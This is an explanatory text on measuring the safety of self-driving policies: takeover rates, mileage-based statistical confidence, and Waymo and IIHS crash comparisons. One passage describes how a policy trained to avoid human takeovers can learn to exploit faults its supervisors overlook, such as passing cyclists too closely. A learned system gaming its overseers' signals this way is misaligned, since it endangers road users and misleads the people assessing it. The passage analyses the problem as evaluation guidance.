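A takeover rate can fall because the policy drives better or because it is driving on easier roads. Suppose a policy needs ten takeovers per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.5 on motorways. If 80 percent of its miles are in the city, the overall rate is 8.1 per 1,000 miles. If the city share drops to 20 percent, the rate falls to 2.4, even though the policy has not changed.

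The supervisor's behavior can change too. Someone who has watched a car brake late a hundred times, and stop every time, may no longer intervene. This could be because they know the car well or because they have become complacent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that if neither the car nor the supervisor notices a hazard and luck prevents a crash, there is no disengagement to record. They also warn that judging companies by their disengagement rate rewards them for lowering the rate rather than the danger. The simplest way to lower the rate is to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

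If a policy makes *D* dangerous errors, the supervisor misses a share *m* of them and also takes over unnecessarily *U* times, the number of takeovers is

*T* = *D*(1 − *m*) + *U*

and the number of dangerous errors left uncorrected is *Dm*. Two systems can have the same *T* for very different reasons:

| Over 10,000 miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the policy | 16 | 40 |
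| Errors the supervisor corrects | 15 | 18 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 5 | 2 |
| All takeovers | 20 | 20 |
| Takeovers per 1,000 miles | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous errors left uncorrected | 1 | 22 |

System B's policy makes two and a half times as many dangerous errors, and its supervisor fails to correct 22 times as many. During training, the missed-intervention rate κ counts these uncorrected errors, which a takeover rate leaves out.

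Telling the two systems apart requires someone to judge every takeover and search the driving in between for missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a log with this level of detail for a program that allows or blocks another program's driving decisions. In their invented example, the car is closing on an object at 7.3 metres per second. The program intervenes needlessly at 22.4 metres, then allows a decision it should have blocked at 20.9 metres. A log that records only whether the program was wrong would have identical entries for these two errors. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who work from such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

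To judge a takeover, analysts have to work out what the car would have done without it. They usually do this in a simulator, so their judgment depends on how realistic the simulated car and traffic are.

Takeover rates are even weaker evidence when the policy was trained to avoid takeovers, as HACO's was, because the policy learns which behavior its supervisors don't correct. If they dislike sudden swerves but rarely notice how close the car passes to cyclists, the policy can reduce takeovers by giving cyclists less room. The same supervisors would probably miss this fault when testing the policy afterward. Testing with new supervisors would provide better evidence, as would a measurement not used in training, such as the recorded distance to each cyclist.

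### Comparing versions by their takeovers

Takeover rates work much better for comparing two versions of a system on the same route, with the same supervisors and the same written criteria for taking over. Suppose each version drives 1,000 miles, and the supervisors do not know which one is running. They take over 40 times with the old version and 22 times with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Developers can get such a result in weeks, and each takeover also gives them a specific problem to investigate.

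Takeover trends can also help with planning. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted standard software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo disengagement data and used them to forecast later disengagements. But they reject using such forecasts for safety decisions, because a long improving trend does not guarantee that the latest update is an improvement, and the forecast will not reflect a bad update until failures start to occur.

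### Miles without a death

Counting deaths or crashes avoids most of the supervisor's influence if nobody is supervising, but it requires a great deal of driving. The calculation is the same as for a perfect result on Bench2Drive, with miles in place of routes. To show with confidence *C* that the probability of a fatal failure per mile is no higher than *F*, the car has to drive

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

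miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used this formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109. With *C* at 0.95, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

The 95 percent is a confidence level, not the probability that the cars are safe. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

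More frequent events require fewer miles:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

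The last row gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Counting crashes instead of deaths shortens the test, but a lower crash rate doesn't establish a lower death rate. A car that never bumps into anything while parking but fails to detect pedestrians at night could have fewer crashes than a human driver and more deaths. The human figures are also less certain for minor crashes, because many drivers never report them. Kalra and Paddock note that the true human crash rate might be 382 per 100 million miles instead of 190.

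California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a light vehicle can move on to driverless testing, and another 50,000 before its maker can apply to deploy it. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as about 30 times the reported human rate, at 95 percent confidence. The required testing can therefore reveal a bad system, but makers need mainly other evidence to show that a system is good.

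Zhao and colleagues show how other evidence can reduce the mileage needed. Suppose engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and simulation and checks of its backup systems justify 90 percent confidence that they succeeded. That is odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. In the worst case compatible with those beliefs, a car that missed the target is only slightly worse than a human driver, and 69 million miles without a death are enough to reach those odds. If the initial confidence is only 10 percent, the car needs 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation. The reduction depends on how well the developer can justify the initial 90 percent.

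### When the software changes

The RAND formula assumes that the failure rate never changes, but developers often update their software. The strictest response is to restart the mileage count after every update, but then no active project could ever reach 275 million miles. Developers can justify adding the old and new miles together only if they are certain the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the cases in between. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If engineers are 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the old version had strong evidence behind it before it drove a mile, while the case for the new one rests on a comparison with a 20 percent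 chance of being wrong. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

### Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo has the largest published record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

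The crash counts below are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with no allowance for error in the human rate.

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
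| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt is about whether the comparison is fair. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because police records miss about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Some Waymo cars drive empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure, but the count also includes people outside the car, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures do not show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver, which is the standard in the UN rules.

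The improvement varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15, a 96 percent reduction. An earlier study of 56.7 million miles found the same reduction, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate, and these now make up almost half of the total.

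Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate differs from that of human drivers. The formula applies only to a single unchanging system, and Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software versions. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

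The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance variation in that count, the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 percent. There were 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

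The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, over a later and much longer period. Both figures could be right if the cars avoid severe crashes much better than minor ones.

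IIHS chose its own methods but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's website also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. The institute mainly criticizes the federal data, for which companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company, so the strong results describe only Waymo.

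### Supervised systems

According to IIHS, the automated driving widely sold to the public is Level 2. The crash record of such a car reflects the combined performance of the driver and the machine, just as crashes during training reflect the mixed policy.

Suppose one policy makes an error that would cause a crash every 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 999 out of 1,000 of them. Another makes such an error every 100,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and catches only nine out of ten. Each car crashes once per million miles from these errors, which is below the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in ordinary American traffic. Without their drivers, the first car would crash 100 times as often as the second.

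Supervised cars are also hard to compare with ordinary ones. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so a comparison with all human driving may compare motorway miles in good weather with city miles in the rain. Analysts must also decide how to count a crash that happens three seconds after the driver takes over. If they attribute it to the driver, the system's record leaves out crashes in which the person took over too late.

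A good driving record under human supervision can justify continued use with the same kind of supervisor. To justify removing the supervisor, a developer would need to know how many errors people corrected and what would have happened without each correction, which a takeover count doesn't show.

### A policy trained in CARLA

Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where it operates, but not that a policy trained by takeover in CARLA would do the same. The record covers a whole service, including its sensors, vehicles, backup systems, choice of streets, and remote staff who give the cars information in unusual situations. A CARLA policy that steers by camera has almost none of these.

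Waymo's miles could support a safety claim about another system only to the extent that there is good reason to believe the other system is at least as safe. In Zhao and colleagues' model for software updates, if engineers are 90 percent confident in the first system but no more than 10 percent confident that the second is as safe, the first system's miles add nothing to the case for the second, however many there are. A developer who trained a new policy in CARLA would need evidence about the policy itself to build that confidence.
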